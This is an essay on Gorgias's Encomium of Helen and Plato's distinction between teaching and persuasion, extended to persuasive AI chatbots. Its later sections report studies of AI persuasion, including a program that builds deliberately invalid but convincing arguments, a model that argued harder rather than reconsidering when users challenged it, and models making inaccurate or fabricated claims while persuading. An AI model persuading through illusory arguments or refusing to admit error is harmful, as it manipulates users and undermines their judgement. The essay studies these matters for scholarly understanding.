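Socrates therefore proposes to test the candidates from childhood, exposing them to fears and pleasures as trainers expose colts to noise, and to reject anyone who gives way.

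Much of this could have come from the *Helen*, including the sorcery and the idea that a deceived person is in some sense a victim. If Helen rightly believed that she should stay and Paris argued her out of it, Plato would agree that she lost the belief unwillingly. But he counts argument as theft, not force. This explains better than Gorgias does why persuaded people seem willing. Someone who is overpowered knows it and usually struggles, while someone who has been robbed by stealth may not notice until later. It also makes resistance easier to imagine, since people who know there are thieves about can guard against them. Socrates evidently expects some of his candidates to pass.

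Plato separates teaching from persuasion most sharply in the *Timaeus*. At 27d–28a, a passage reprinted in Prometheus Trust's *Knowledge and opinion in Plato's philosophy* (2023), he says that intelligence and reason grasp what always is and never changes, while opinion and the senses deal with what comes into being and passes away. At 51e, he adds that we get understanding through teaching and true opinion through persuasion, and that persuasion can change true opinion but not understanding. Everyone has some true opinions, he says, but only the gods and a few human beings have understanding.

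Plato's view that persuasion cannot change understanding directly contradicts Gorgias's claim that persuasion can stamp any impression on the soul. But it gives ordinary people little protection. Hardly anyone has understanding, and if its objects never change, nobody can have it about whether Menelaus will launch a fleet or whether the Trojans will be kind. On such questions even a philosopher has only opinion, which a good speaker could change. Plato sets a lower bar for knowledge in the *Meno*, where a man can know the road to Larisa by having walked it. In the *Timaeus*, he comes close to agreeing with Gorgias that most people depend on opinion about most things, and disagrees mainly about the exceptions.

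### Whether a hearer can tell

Someone who loses a true belief to a clever argument thinks he has learned better, not that he has been robbed. Socrates distinguishes the two by whether the lost belief was true, but the hearer cannot check this, and if he could tell which of his beliefs were true, he would not need the distinction.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that a man who has learned building is a builder, that a man who has learned music is a musician, and then that a man who has learned justice is just and will never want to act unjustly. Gorgias accepts this last step, although many people seem to know what is just and do something else. Polus protests that only shame made Gorgias admit earlier that he would teach justice to a pupil who did not know it. Socrates says that it would take a long discussion to find the truth. Gorgias has changed his position through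 short questions and answers, the method Plato most admired, but it is still unclear whether Socrates has taught him anything.

The *Phaedrus* suggests a better test of teaching than how the hearer feels. Plato has Socrates complain that written words are like paintings, which look alive but cannot answer questions. He prefers the word in the mind of a learner, which can defend itself. Like the listener who understands why the moon's light must come from the sun, such a learner can answer objections that his teacher never mentioned. A hearer can test himself by looking for objections and seeing whether he can answer them.

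The line between teaching and persuading is real, but people often discover too late whether they were taught or persuaded. An Athenian juror had to vote the same day, and Helen had to decide before the ship sailed. Listeners can get some help in advance by noticing whether the speaker is willing to be questioned. Socrates insists on questioning at the start of the *Gorgias*, when he asks Gorgias to save his long speeches for another time and give short answers. However, an honest speaker may have no chance to take questions from a crowd of several hundred, and some dishonest speakers may be very good at answering them.

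### The patient who refused his medicine

The hardest case for Plato is one he gives to Gorgias himself. At 456b of the *Gorgias*, Gorgias says he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see a patient who would not take his medicine or submit to surgery or cautery. When the doctor could not persuade the patient, Gorgias says he did so "by no other art than that of rhetoric".

By Socrates's definition, Gorgias has persuaded this patient without teaching him, since Gorgias is no doctor and the patient still knows nothing about medicine. Yet the patient is better off. He now has the true opinion that he should accept treatment, and according to the *Meno*, true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. The opinion only has to last until the treatment is over. The comparison with cookery doesn't fit either, because Gorgias has persuaded him to accept the pain of being burned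 with a hot iron. The doctor's knowledge did not help the patient until Gorgias persuaded him to accept treatment.

Socrates never replies to the example. He moves on to the claim that an orator could defeat a doctor before a crowd, which is much easier to attack. But Plato has a partial answer. The doctor knew that the drug would help, and Gorgias only persuaded the patient to take it. He could have persuaded the patient just as well if he had been accompanying a quack. Gorgias goes on to boast that if he and a doctor competed in any city for the post of public physician, the city would choose him. He presents this as further proof of the same power, but his next patient would then be treated by someone without a doctor's knowledge. The first patient benefited because Gorgias happened to be with a real doctor, not because of anything in rhetoric itself.

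That answer shows that persuasion needs someone with knowledge to direct it, but not that doctors can do without persuasion. Plato seems to have recognised this later. In the *Laws*, his last work, he describes a doctor for free citizens who discusses the illness with the patient and his friends, teaches the patient as much as he can, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded him. This doctor teaches and persuades in the same conversation. A patient might understand some of the explanation and take the rest on trust, and it would be hard to say exactly where he stopped learning and began merely to believe.

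### An art that would know souls

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato asks what a genuine art of speaking would be like. Socrates defines rhetoric as an art of leading the soul with words, in private conversation as well as in courts and assemblies. This definition is much broader than the one in the *Gorgias*, and it covers both Paris's persuasion of Helen and Socrates' own conversations.

Socrates then takes up the comparison with drugs. He imagines a man who claims to be a doctor because he can make people hot or cold, or make them vomit. Phaedrus, the young man Socrates is talking to, says that real doctors would ask him whether he also knew whom to treat, when, and how much to give, and would think him mad if he did not. Socrates says the same of teachers who can make a speech pitiful or threatening but do not know when to do so. They have learned the preliminaries of an art and mistaken them for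 the art itself. This is a fair criticism of the *Helen*, in which Gorgias lists the effects of different drugs and speeches but never mentions the dose.

A true orator would have to study the soul as a doctor studies the body. He would learn what kinds of soul and speech there are, which speeches persuade which souls, and why. He would then have to recognise each kind of person when he met one, and know when to speak and when to keep quiet. This offers a reason, which Gorgias did not provide, why a speech might persuade one listener and fail with another.

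The speaker would also have to know the truth about his subject, even if he wanted to mislead people. Socrates argues that deception works through resemblances. A speaker leads his audience from one thing to its opposite in small steps, each resembling the last, and only someone who knows what the things are can judge how alike they look. Deception works best with words such as "justice" and "good", whose meaning people dispute, and worst with words such as "iron".

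Plato therefore readmits persuasion and gives it more power than before. Socrates says that one kind of soul is "necessarily persuaded" by certain speeches and another is not. The Greek phrase contains *anankē*, the word Gorgias uses for compulsion in his defence of Helen. A speaker who had mastered this art could choose the speech that a soul like Helen's could not resist. He could also deceive people well, since Socrates has just argued that knowing the truth is the best preparation for doing so. Plato's only safeguard is an idea Gorgias quickly accepted, that someone who really knows what is just will not want to do wrong.

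Werner (2010), in *Rhetoric and Philosophy in Plato's Phaedrus*, agrees that Plato shares the orators' view that a proposal persuades people when it seems plausible given what they already believe. But he argues that the true art of rhetoric is an ideal no human speaker can reach, because it requires precise and complete knowledge of the soul, and Socrates says earlier in the dialogue that only a god could describe what the soul really is. Many scholars think Socrates's own speech in praise of love exemplifies the true art. Werner replies that the speech is full of claims about the soul before birth and after death, which nobody alive could know to be true. In his view, Plato is urging orators to give up oratory and take up philosophical discussion, which comes closer to the ideal than any set speech.

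If Werner is right, Plato has not approved of any actual persuader. But his standard seems too strict for the comparison with medicine. No doctor knows everything about the body, yet Plato does not conclude that there are no doctors. If partial knowledge is enough to practise medicine, it is not obvious why a speaker who knows a good deal about his subject and audience could not practise rhetoric.

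### The boxer's defence

Gorgias answers his critics differently, arguing that rhetoric is a neutral skill that people can use well or badly. At 456c–457c he compares it to boxing. If a trained boxer beats up his father and mother, nobody should hate or banish his trainer, who taught him to fight enemies and wrongdoers. Gorgias blames the pupil for misusing what he learned, and he defends teachers of rhetoric in the same way.

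Barney (2010), in *Gorgias' Defense*, thinks this defence fails completely and that Plato meant it to be funny. She finds two arguments in it. The first compares rhetoric to boxing. She replies that boxers hardly ever attack their parents, so nobody blames their trainers. Teachers of rhetoric need a defence because people misuse it all the time. The second argument is that Gorgias teaches rhetoric for just use, but he never says how he ensures this, and giving his pupils no new reason to do wrong is not enough. Barney cites the case in the *Republic* of a man who borrows weapons from a friend who then goes mad. Returning them would be wrong, even though it would give the friend no new motive to hurt anyone.

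Gorgias has also just been boasting that rhetoric will make the doctor and the trainer one's slaves. Barney compares the appeal to just use with the small print on a drug that its makers have promoted too hard. In her view, Gorgias holds two ideas of rhetoric that do not fit together. In one, it is a way of controlling other people for one's own benefit. In the other, it is an expertise about justice that serves the whole community, as medicine does. Socrates brings out the conflict by getting him to accept three statements that cannot all be true:

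- Orators have learned justice.
- Anyone who has learned justice acts justly.
- Orators sometimes act unjustly.

Many commentators have wondered why Gorgias accepts the second of these so easily. Barney argues that Gorgias needs it, because he can promise that his pupils will use rhetoric justly only if learning it makes them just.

Rhetoric also differs from boxing in whom it acts on. A boxer hits an opponent who has agreed to fight and can hit back. An orator has an opponent too, but he works on the jurors, who have not trained for the contest and are supposed to be judging it.

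Later writers nevertheless took up the defence and improved it. Isocrates used it twice. In his *Nicocles*, from about 370 BC, he says that critics who object to public speaking because some speakers lie should also object to wealth, strength and courage, since people use these to do harm. In the *Antidosis* he adds the examples of heirs who use their fortunes to abuse their fellow citizens and trained soldiers who turn on them. He says we punish the offenders and do not blame whoever gave them the money or the training. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric*, at 1355b, that all good things except virtue can do harm, especially the most useful, such as health, wealth and military command. He also thinks it absurd to be ashamed of being unable to defend oneself with one's body but not ashamed of being unable to do so with speech, which is more distinctively human. Several centuries later, the Roman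 teacher Quintilian suggested that by the critics' reasoning we should give up food, because it sometimes makes us ill, and houses, because they sometimes fall down.

Good things such as bicycles can be misused, and Barney accepts that this defeats one argument against rhetoric, that anything people can use to do harm is bad. But Plato had a different objection, that rhetoric is by nature a way of seeming to know, which makes ignorant people trust a speaker who is ignorant himself. If he is right, harm is the normal result of rhetoric and not an occasional misuse. The bicycle example doesn't show whether he is right. Barney suspects that Isocrates and Aristotle misread him deliberately.

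Plato accepts the principle that Isocrates and Aristotle found absurd, though not in his attack on rhetoric. In the *Meno* and the *Euthydemus*, Socrates argues that health, strength and wealth are not good in themselves because they sometimes harm us. Only wisdom is good in itself, because it enables us to use them properly. Barney suggests, admitting that this is speculation, that Plato had something like the neutral-skill defence in mind and accepted its supposedly ridiculous consequence.

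Barney's criticism of Isocrates and Aristotle is convincing, but it leaves them with a good reply. Isocrates also argued that people could not deliberate together without the art of speaking, and Aristotle argued that rhetoric on the whole favours what is true and just. Both were thinking of speakers who give a jury true beliefs for decent reasons. Such a speaker does not teach in Plato's sense, but he need not pretend to, and the guide to Larisa shows how useful true belief can be. Plato could say that this speaker is practising justice, not rhetoric. But then "rhetoric" would mean only the bad kind, and his claim that rhetoric is bad by nature would be true by definition. Barney sees this danger and says it would be nice to know how the argument ends.

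Plato was willing to use persuasion without teaching. Just after the passage about stolen beliefs in the *Republic*, Socrates proposes to tell the citizens "one noble lie", that they were all born from the earth and that a god mixed gold into some of them, silver into others, and iron or brass into the rest. The lie is supposed to make people care more for the city and one another. Socrates hopes to persuade even the rulers, who have just passed his tests for resisting deception. Glaucon doubts that the first generation will believe it but thinks their descendants will. Plato evidently thought the speaker's knowledge and good intentions could justify giving people a false belief, which is close to saying that persuasion is a neutral skill.

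### A drug for memory

The word *pharmakon* appears again near the end of the *Phaedrus*, in Socrates' story about the invention of writing. The Egyptian god Theuth offers letters to King Thamus as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop using their memories. Theuth has found a *pharmakon* for reminding, not for memory, he says, and his pupils will read a great deal without instruction and seem wise when they are not. Socrates makes the same complaint about rhetoric in the *Gorgias*, that it gives people the appearance of knowledge without teaching them anything.

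The French philosopher Jacques Derrida made this story the centre of his essay *Plato's Pharmacy* (1968). He pointed out that translators must choose between "remedy" and "poison", which hides the double meaning of the Greek word *pharmakon*. Harold North Fowler's English translation, for example, uses "elixir". Derrida argued that Plato needs to separate the good *pharmakon* from the bad one, and living speech from dead writing, but repeatedly blurs both distinctions in his own wording. Socrates calls the best kind of speech a word written in the learner's soul, a metaphor taken from the writing he is criticising. Gorgias had already called speech a drug, and in the *Meno*, Meno complains that Socrates has bewitched and drugged him with his questions. If Socrates' teaching also works like a drug, the line between teaching and persuading looks much less secure.

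One objection to the claim that Plato cannot tell a remedy from a poison is that a word can have two meanings without anyone confusing the things it refers to. The same drug can cure one patient and kill another, and a doctor who knows his patients can still say which it will do. Phaedrus makes a similar point when he says that real doctors would ask whom to treat and how much to give. Thamus does not rely on the ambiguity either, since he says what writing is a drug for, and Socrates later allows that it is useful for reminding people of what they already know. The objection works in principle, but it depends on someone knowing souls well enough to prescribe for them, and no human being does if Werner is right.

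## Readings that apply the argument to persuasive machines

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from an enormous quantity of text which words are likely to follow which. Unlike writing, which Plato complained cannot answer questions, chatbots can reply to objections, and they will argue for almost anything on request. Several recent writers have therefore turned to the sophists to understand them. Hardly any of these writers use the *Encomium of Helen*. Most have in mind Plato's criticisms of the sophists, or the modern sense of "sophist", a clever arguer who does not care about the truth.

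### Speech without a speaker

Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, starts with the period before the Greeks relied on writing. Following Eric Havelock and Walter Ong, who studied cultures without writing, he supposes that early Greeks did not separate a word from the person speaking it. To them, a word was a sound from a living body that touched the listener's body through the ear. Sarra thinks this explains why the Greeks linked Persuasion with Aphrodite, and why neither the humble nor the powerful could resist her.

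Writing broke this connection because it let people examine, take apart and copy words in their author's absence. Printing went further, and AI is the latest stage, since machines can now assemble new speech themselves. Persuasion can therefore pass from a machine to a person, from a person to a machine, or between two machines.

Sarra mentions Plato's *Gorgias* in a footnote but never the *Encomium*, although its description of speech as having the "smallest and most invisible body" would have suited him. The *Encomium* also complicates his history. Gorgias's example of a speech that sways a crowd is a skilfully written one. Athenians could buy a speech from a professional writer and recite it in court as their own, so words could already persuade when someone other than their author spoke them, and Gorgias did not think this weakened them.

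Sarra's distinction between persuasion and persuasiveness is more useful than his history. Persuasion is a psychological effect, which advertisers and propagandists try to produce by any means that works. Persuasiveness is a quality that an argument shows by holding up against objections in a particular dispute. A persuasive argument may persuade nobody, for example because the judge is prejudiced. Other people can then criticise the judge for preferring a view that has not faced the same objections.

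Gorgias doesn't make this distinction, since he sorts speeches only by their effects. He might reply that philosophers' arguments also hold up only until the next speaker challenges them. But a court has to decide on a particular day, and Sarra can answer that it should choose the argument that has best survived objections so far.

Sarra sees no technical barrier to AI producing both persuasion and persuasiveness, although models still state falsehoods fluently. He worries more about the premises they argue from. Lawyers argue from *endoxa*, opinions shared by most people or by the most respected experts, and choosing the right ones for a case takes judgement. A language model tends to supply the opinions that are most common in its training text, so heavy use of it could make people think more alike. In Gorgias's terms, the machine would persuade people through their opinions while also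 influencing what those opinions are.

### Arguers for hire

In *Hypersuasion* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi warned that AI would influence people more deeply and on a larger scale than earlier means of persuasion. AI is cheap, always available and relentless, and it can fit its messages to each person. Floridi cites Burtell and Woodside (2023), who pointed out in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. They also expected increasingly humanlike systems to form lasting relationships with their users and so become more persuasive.

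Floridi's warning depends on what the technology can do, not on Gorgias's argument. It is also a weaker claim than the compulsion thesis, because people could still refuse what a machine proposed even if it were far more persuasive than any human.

McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, finds Floridi unnecessarily alarmist. People are wary of speakers who may not have their interests at heart, and McKenna doubts that any technology will overcome this wariness. This prediction was based on studies of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which much stronger ones have since replaced. But McKenna's main argument does not depend on how persuasive the machines are.

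McKenna deliberately takes a favourable case, in which a company uses AI to give people genuine reasons for something the company believes, such as that they should vaccinate their children. McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind because of good arguments, since that is responding to evidence. Someone who cannot check the facts has to judge the source, but human sources also lie and make mistakes.

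McKenna gives more weight to a worry based on John Stuart Mill, who held that people understand a view only if they know the case against it. If everyone relied on machines to summarise the arguments, eventually nobody might understand them. McKenna is undecided about this, because it is unclear why people would stop arguing and reading for themselves.

A human persuader normally has to believe what he says, or at least seem to, but a language model will argue to one user that eating meat is wrong and to the next that there is nothing wrong with it. McKenna therefore compares it to a sophist, an "arguer for hire" who supplies a case for any conclusion.

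The comparison is with sophists in general, and McKenna admits that their bad reputation may be undeserved. That reputation does suit Gorgias in one respect, because he took opposite views of persuaded people in his defenses of Helen and Palamedes.

McKenna's main concern is who controls the supply of arguments, since arguers for hire do little harm if both sides can hire one. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people depend on newspapers, universities and one another for a fair sample of the arguments on each side. McKenna calls this the marketplace of arguments. With AI, a company can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, but very few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those few could determine which arguments most people hear. Even if they meant well, they might be wrong about which conclusions are true.

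Gorgias took the philosophers' disputes to show how unstable opinion is. He did not go on to say that this instability also protects listeners, as long as they hear another speaker. Helen heard only Paris, and a public that got its arguments from two or three companies could end up in her position even if none of those arguments was hard to resist.

Plato's character Gorgias would have found the prospect of persuasive machines attractive. He claims that persuasion gives human beings their freedom and also lets a speaker rule over others in his own city. Brown (2024) quotes this claim in *The Dangerous Game of Persuasion*, an essay on the Greeks that does not discuss AI, and comments that persuaded citizens agree freely, but that the persuaders still rule them.

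A weak point in McKenna's argument is that leading models are expensive to build but not to use. Anyone can ask a chatbot for the best case against the company that made it, and some models are free to download. AI therefore makes arguments cheaper to produce for small groups as well as large companies. How far the companies dominate depends on what they train their models to refuse or favour, and on how many people use anything else.

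### A machine that argues badly on purpose

In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, Clark and Bringsjord (2024) say that the sophists "have been resurrected" as machines. They define sophistry as arguing to persuade while knowing that the argument is, or quite possibly is, invalid or based on a false premise. They name Gorgias as a famous sophist, and a note refers to his boasts in Plato's dialogue. But their case concerns sophists in general, with Protagoras as the main example, and is not based on the *Encomium*.

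They have an actual machine to show. In 2010 Clark built a program called the lying machine, which keeps one set of statements about the world and another about what its audience believes. Given a conclusion to promote, it works as follows:

1. It works out whether the conclusion is true.
2. It looks for a chain of steps that leads to the conclusion from things the audience already believes. The steps need not be valid. They only have to be steps that people tend to accept, according to a psychological theory of how human beings reason.
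3. It chooses the chain that people should find easiest to follow, on the assumption that easy steps seem credible, and puts it into English.

The program relies on illusions like this one, in which exactly one of two statements about a hand of cards is true: "If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace" and "If there is not a king in the hand, there is an ace." Nearly everyone concludes that there is an ace, but there cannot be one, because one of the statements must be false. An if-then statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and the second part of both statements is "there is an ace."

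Clark tested the program's arguments on people solving short reasoning problems, some straightforward and some with a trap of this kind. People working alone were 22 percentage points less accurate on the problems with traps. For people who had read the program's arguments, the gap was 68 points. In another experiment, Clark showed people the program's bad arguments beside valid ones for the right answer, and they still preferred the bad ones. They also remained confident throughout.

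Futter suggested that a bad argument can give listeners a false sense that its conclusion follows, but he did not explain how a speaker produces this sense. Clark's program shows one way. It also supports Socrates's remark in the *Phaedrus* that a good deceiver needs to know the truth, because the program begins by working out the right answer.

Gorgias says people are easy to persuade because they are ignorant, but that does not explain the card problem. The people in Clark's experiments had all the facts they needed and could have found the mistake by writing out the possibilities. Clark and Bringsjord therefore recommend teaching formal logic from elementary school onwards and building programs that detect invalid reasoning. Logic lessons would not have helped Helen if Paris took her by force.

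Clark and Bringsjord deny that language models are sophists. A sophist has beliefs about the argument and the audience, and in their view a language model has none, because it only performs calculations on numbers that stand for pieces of words. Human sophists can use it as an instrument. They contrast it with people, who can hold facts in mind and think before they speak. This contrast has been less clear since 2024, because many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Clark and Bringsjord expected that someone would soon combine a language model's fluency with the lying machine's model of its audience.

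### Chatbots as a *pharmakon*

Several recent essays call AI a *pharmakon*, a word they take from Plato's story of Theuth and Thamus, usually by way of Derrida, rather than from Gorgias. Shahid, in *Plato's Warning About AI*, calls AI "our newest pharmakon" because tools that preserve knowledge also change it. According to Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked ancient Greece*, AI can help a writer who has knowledge and judgement to test and revise ideas, but someone who uses it as a substitute for knowledge and judgement gets fluent prose without understanding.

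These essays are about how a tool affects the mind of the person using it, while Gorgias's comparison is about how a speaker's words affect someone else. One of Alexander and Lichtenberg's examples involves an audience. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a newspaper article about the bond market, and he confirmed that it was AI-generated after readers had run it through a detection program. Anyone the article convinced had been reading AI-generated text under Druckenmiller's name, much as an Athenian jury might hear a litigant recite a speech he had bought.

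In *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon*, Lvovsky finds three kinds of language in Plato. Living speech comes from a mind that knows, and it stands up to questioning. A sophist's speech adapts to the listener but fails under serious questioning, and writing cannot answer at all. Lvovsky argues that a chatbot fits none of these descriptions, because it answers and adapts although there is nobody behind it. He does not count it as a sophist because a language model has no intentions, whereas a sophist intends to deceive. Following Derrida, he adds that speech is both useful and dangerous because it can adapt.

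Lvovsky uses Plato's conception of the sophist rather than the one in the *Encomium*. Gorgias's astronomers may well believe what they teach, yet they still replace one opinion with another in their listeners' minds. If speech works like a drug, its effect on the listener should not depend on whether anyone intended it.

Popova and Prokopenko (2025) list the *Encomium* among their references in *ASTÉISM 2.0*. They study asteism, a figure of speech that balances praise and blame, and trace it back to the ambivalence of Gorgias and Protagoras. When a chatbot produces asteism, they argue, the rhetorical form has no rhetorician behind it. Users make up for the missing intention by reading more into the words, so they are in effect talking to their own echo. Asteism would fit the reading of the *Encomium* in which Gorgias's praise of Helen is really blame. But Popova and Prokopenko draw on Gorgias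 for ambivalence, and they do not say that speech compels anyone.

Nobody seems to have worked through the *Encomium* itself with chatbots in mind. Doing so is worthwhile because the speech fits chatbots better in some places, and worse in others, than general comparisons to sophists suggest.

### Where Gorgias's account fits

Gorgias's idea that speech gets its power from people's ignorance is the part of his argument that best applies to persuasive machines. Someone who asks a chatbot how a tax cut would affect economic growth is in much the same position as Helen hearing about Troy. As McKenna says, people who cannot check the figures in an argument have to fall back on judging its source. Helen could at least look at Paris while he spoke. Unlike Helen, the chatbot's user can check the figures elsewhere, but only if she makes the effort and uses a source other than another chatbot.

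*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* takes this further, without relying on the sophists. If AI became much better than people at persuading but not reliably truthful, anyone who found an argument convincing would have less reason to think its conclusion true, since a false conclusion could have come with an equally convincing argument. The juror who acquits Helen has the same difficulty. Philosophers call this kind of doubt an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to distrust how one reached a belief rather than evidence that the belief is false.

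The indifference to truth in Gorgias's account of speech partly applies to language models. When Gorgias lists what speeches do, he leaves out whether they are true, and a language model can argue a true or a false case with equal fluency. McKenna, like Clark and Bringsjord, borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who called people bullshitters if they did not care whether what they said was true. But the indifference is not complete in either case, since developers also train models to give correct answers, and Gorgias says in his first sentence that truth best suits a speech.

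Adapting to the hearer is central to what Floridi fears, but Gorgias says little about it. Plato wanted the orator to learn which speeches persuade which souls, so a chatbot that knows its user's age, politics and worries is closer to Plato's ideal orator than to Paris. Sarra points out that a system can personalise its messages only by processing a lot of information about the person, so this kind of persuasion always intrudes on privacy. Plato's orator would also have had to know his listeners intimately, but Plato does not discuss whether they would object.

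Adaptation also weakens Plato's best defence, which was to question the speaker. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study in which 244 business consultants worked with a language model. When they challenged its analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. A speaker's willingness to take questions is therefore a good sign only if the speaker might admit error.

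### Where it does not fit

Gorgias's argument in section 12 depends on a persuader who does wrong and can be blamed instead of Helen. If a chatbot talks someone into something that nobody planned, there may be no one in Paris's role to blame. McKenna treats AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, and identifies the persuader as whoever uses it to persuade. This works for a political campaign but less well for a system that persuades people by accident.

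Sarra thinks any definition of persuasion faces a problem when applied to machines. If persuading requires an intention, calling a machine persuasive treats it as human, but if it doesn't, anything people do after receiving a message might count as the result of persuasion. In *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, Hinton (2025) objects to settling the matter by defining communication as something only humans do with each other, because this assumes what it ought to prove.

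More of Gorgias's argument applies to accidental persuasion than his commentators on AI have noticed. In section 8 he calls speech, rather than the speaker, a powerful lord, so he describes the force of words with little reference to whoever utters them. In his account of sight, soldiers panic when they see armour although nobody has argued with them, and a woman who falls in love at a glance is unlucky. A chatbot that persuades by accident belongs with these cases. A modern Gorgias could say that its user has suffered a misfortune and that nobody has wronged her.

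The spoken voice matters less to the comparison with chatbots than it might seem to. Although Gorgias wrote his rhymes for the ear and most people read chatbots' output, he thought a written speech could sway a crowd, and some chatbots now talk aloud.

A larger difference is the number of chances to persuade. Paris had one visit to Sparta to persuade Helen, and once the ship had sailed she could not easily change her mind. People go back to a chatbot day after day, so they have time to think and to ask somebody else, which makes it harder to claim that the machine overpowered them. But the small effects of many conversations can also add up, as Burtell and Woodside expected in lasting relationships. Greek medicine used both single violent purges and week-long courses of whey, but Gorgias seems to have been thinking only of the purge when he compared speech to a drug.

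### The astronomers' reply

The best objection to the whole comparison is that chatbots inform people as well as persuade them. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us* notes that AI can give accurate explanations and help people make informed decisions, and concludes that its persuasive ability can serve good or bad purposes. If someone asks why the moon has phases and gets a correct explanation, it seems perverse to say the chatbot has drugged her.

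Gorgias could answer that this was true of the astronomers too. In a translation of section 13 in Sententiae Antiquae's *More on the Pharmacology of Language* (2021), they alter beliefs "by undermining one idea and developing another one". Anaxagoras was right that the moon gets its light from the sun, so he was informing anyone he told. But most of his listeners could not check and would have believed him just as readily if he had been wrong. A chatbot user who accepts a correct answer on trust is in the same position.

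The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a true answer cannot also persuade, but it does not cover every user. Anaxagoras's listeners had to learn what they could from a lecture, whereas someone with a chatbot can keep asking questions until she understands why the moon must look as it does, and then test the explanation by watching the sky.

The reply also makes the comparison less useful as a warning about machines. If a correct astronomy lesson overpowers its hearers as much as Paris's speech did, then every school overpowers its students too. Gorgias does not supply a way to tell good influence from bad, so critics of AI who want to say that chatbots are especially dangerous need another source for one, such as Plato's test of understanding or Sarra's test of surviving objections.

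## Whether any speech is irresistible

Gorgias offered examples of the power of speech but never tested it. Researchers can now do so on a large scale, because a language model can hold thousands of conversations while they record what people thought before and after. The results are useful only if we know which claim they bear on, and Gorgias runs three together:

- Speech often changes minds.
- A given speech would change almost any mind.
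- A person whose mind changed could not have resisted.

To show that speech often changes minds, a researcher needs two groups of people who are alike except that only one hears a speech. Assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average. The difference between the groups' opinions afterwards is the speech's average effect.

To show that a speech would change almost any mind, a researcher also has to know how many hearers changed their minds, including how many of those who started out opposed. The average effect is not enough, because an average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of the audience moved 52 points and the rest did not move at all.

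The compulsion thesis is that the listener could not have resisted, which is a stronger claim than that she did not resist. Nobody can test this directly by repeating the same conversation with the same person and asking her to resist the second time. The nearest substitute is to give some listeners a reason to resist and see whether fewer of them change their minds. If the reason made no difference at all, that would look like compulsion.

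The claim that speech works on almost everyone and the compulsion thesis are more independent than they seem. If someone shouts that a theatre is on fire, nearly everyone leaves, though each of them could have stayed. And a speech might overpower one listener but have no effect on a thousand others, much as peanuts can kill a few people but are harmless to the rest. So counting the people who stayed unmoved can refute the first claim but not the compulsion thesis. Gorgias comes close to saying that speech works on everyone in section 13, where he writes that persuasion stamps the soul as it wishes, but Helen's defence needs only the compulsion thesis.

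### Machines against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding test so far pitted AI systems against people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers came from Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

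In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI partner and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Points gained over the control group |
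|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | six leading models | about 13 |

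The debaters chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they could reopen any of their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at a given point, but this did not reliably improve their results. The researchers made 318 separate estimates for individual human persuaders, and none exceeded the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

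Speech therefore often changes minds, which few people doubted, but the results give less support to the claim that it would change almost any mind. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of people. Even the AI, the best persuader in the experiment, failed to convert just over half of its opponents, although some may have moved part of the way. It also had the advantage of being able to answer each person's objections, which Gorgias could not do when he addressed a crowd.

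### Facts, true and false

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

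*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study in *Science*, had similar results. The researchers had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies assigned at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive. Fitting the argument to the individual, which Floridi feared and Plato wanted his orator to learn, added less than a point.

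Gorgias explained persuasion largely through pleasure, emotion and enchantment, so he would not have expected relevant facts to be the most effective way to persuade people on questions of policy. Helen's accusers could welcome this result, because people who change their minds after hearing such facts seem to have learned something, and McKenna argued that there is nothing irrational in that.

Many of the models' facts were wrong. About 81% of their claims across the whole *Science* study were accurate, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tried would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be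 inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods persuade better than truths by telling one model to make information up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making as many claims as possible, some of which are bound to be wrong.

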